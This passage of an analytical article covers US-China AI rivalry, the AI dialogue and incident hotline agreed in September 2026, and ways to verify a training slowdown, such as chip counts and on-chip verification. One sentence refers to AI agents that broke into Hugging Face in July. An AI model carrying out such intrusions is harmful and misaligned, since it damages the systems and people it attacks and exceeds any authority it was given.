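Some Chinese companies, like OpenAI, aim to build artificial general intelligence. Liang Wenfeng has said in interviews that this is DeepSeek's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it his company's foremost goal in February 2025. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese developers have also worried that a lack of computing power will leave them further behind. Anthropic quotes one at a large cloud company who called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic chose these remarks to support export controls, but they still suggest that the executives want to compete at the frontier.

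China's government puts more emphasis on wide use. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Alibaba and Tencent have commercial reasons to follow, since models that are good enough can still bring in money through the companies' other businesses.

The two aims are compatible, and DeepSeek and Alibaba may combine them differently. Which one dominates matters for Amodei's argument. A country that mainly wants cheap agents in its factories and offices would still gain from an American slowdown, because the models it sold abroad would be closer to the best available, but it would have less reason to spend heavily on pulling ahead. A developer set on artificial general intelligence would probably keep going if it had enough chips. American policymakers can't easily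 tell which aim would prevail once Chinese models caught up, because Chinese developers have so far always been behind.

### The talks agreed in September

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, on 25 and 26 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry avoided a dispute by saying it "respects the US side's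 wording".

Trump's comments set narrow limits on the talks. He said of China, "They want to stop our progress", and that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up" to others. Beijing had made nearly the same accusation about Amodei's essay, so each government suspects the other of using safety to slow it down.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more encouraging on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that on 17 November the public still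 didn't know who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what would follow one. At the end of the month, Amodei could still cite only the hotline.

A hotline could still be useful. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American government operation. A quick, credible explanation could have prevented retaliation. But a hotline works only if the agents' developer promptly tells its own government, and it would not slow development.

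### What each side would need to verify

A promise to report accidents needs little checking, while a limit on speed needs a great deal.

| Agreement | What Washington would need to know | What Beijing would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about incidents | Whether China reports its own incidents | Whether the US reports its own incidents |
| Testing before release | Whether Chinese developers test models before publishing the weights | How closed American models behave, which outsiders can't test fully without the companies' help |
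| A limit on training | Which chips Chinese developers use, including smuggled ones and those they rent abroad | What American companies are training and using internally |

Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could confirm that American companies keep a promise, but Beijing would have to trust people the companies chose. Anthropic and OpenAI bargained hard over what even METR could publish, so they would not readily accept a Chinese inspector, and DeepSeek would probably not readily accept an American one. Both governments might accept a neutral international body, but it would need access that neither has offered.

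Governments could instead count chips. To use *C* calculations in *T* seconds, a developer needs

*C* / (*suT*)

chips, where *s* is a chip's top speed and *u* is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Take a limit of 10 septillion calculations, roughly what Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. At 2 quadrillion calculations a second and an assumed 30% of top speed, about 2,100 of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chips could reach the limit in 90 days. Training usually needs more precise and therefore slower calculations, so the real number might be two to four times higher.

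That is still a small cluster by the standards of modern data centres, and a government could hide it fairly easily. A limit ten times higher would be easier to check, because a developer would need tens of thousands of chips to break it. But at first it would mainly restrain American companies, since they train the largest models. Neither limit would stop a company from making an existing model much stronger through further training.

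Another possibility is on-chip verification, in which chips record or report how their owner uses them. An inspector could check whether someone had linked thousands of chips for one large training run. ChinAI cites on-chip verification as a reason to count lost cooperation among the drawbacks of export controls. The more the controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei, the fewer of their chips will carry a mechanism that American companies designed. Huawei is small for now, and one estimate that Anthropic cites puts its total computing output in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's, but that figure doesn't measure how much of Chinese developers' training could move to Huawei chips.

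For Washington, the American lead can partly make up for weak verification of a slowdown agreement. If both countries agreed to work at half speed and Chinese developers secretly kept racing, the United States would lose half a month of its lead every month, so a seven-month lead would take 14 months of undetected cheating to erase. China would start from behind and fall further back if American developers cheated, so it would need much better verification to accept the same deal. Anthropic's advice to negotiate from a large lead is therefore more attractive in Washington than in Beijing, where a shared slowdown might look like an agreement to stay second.
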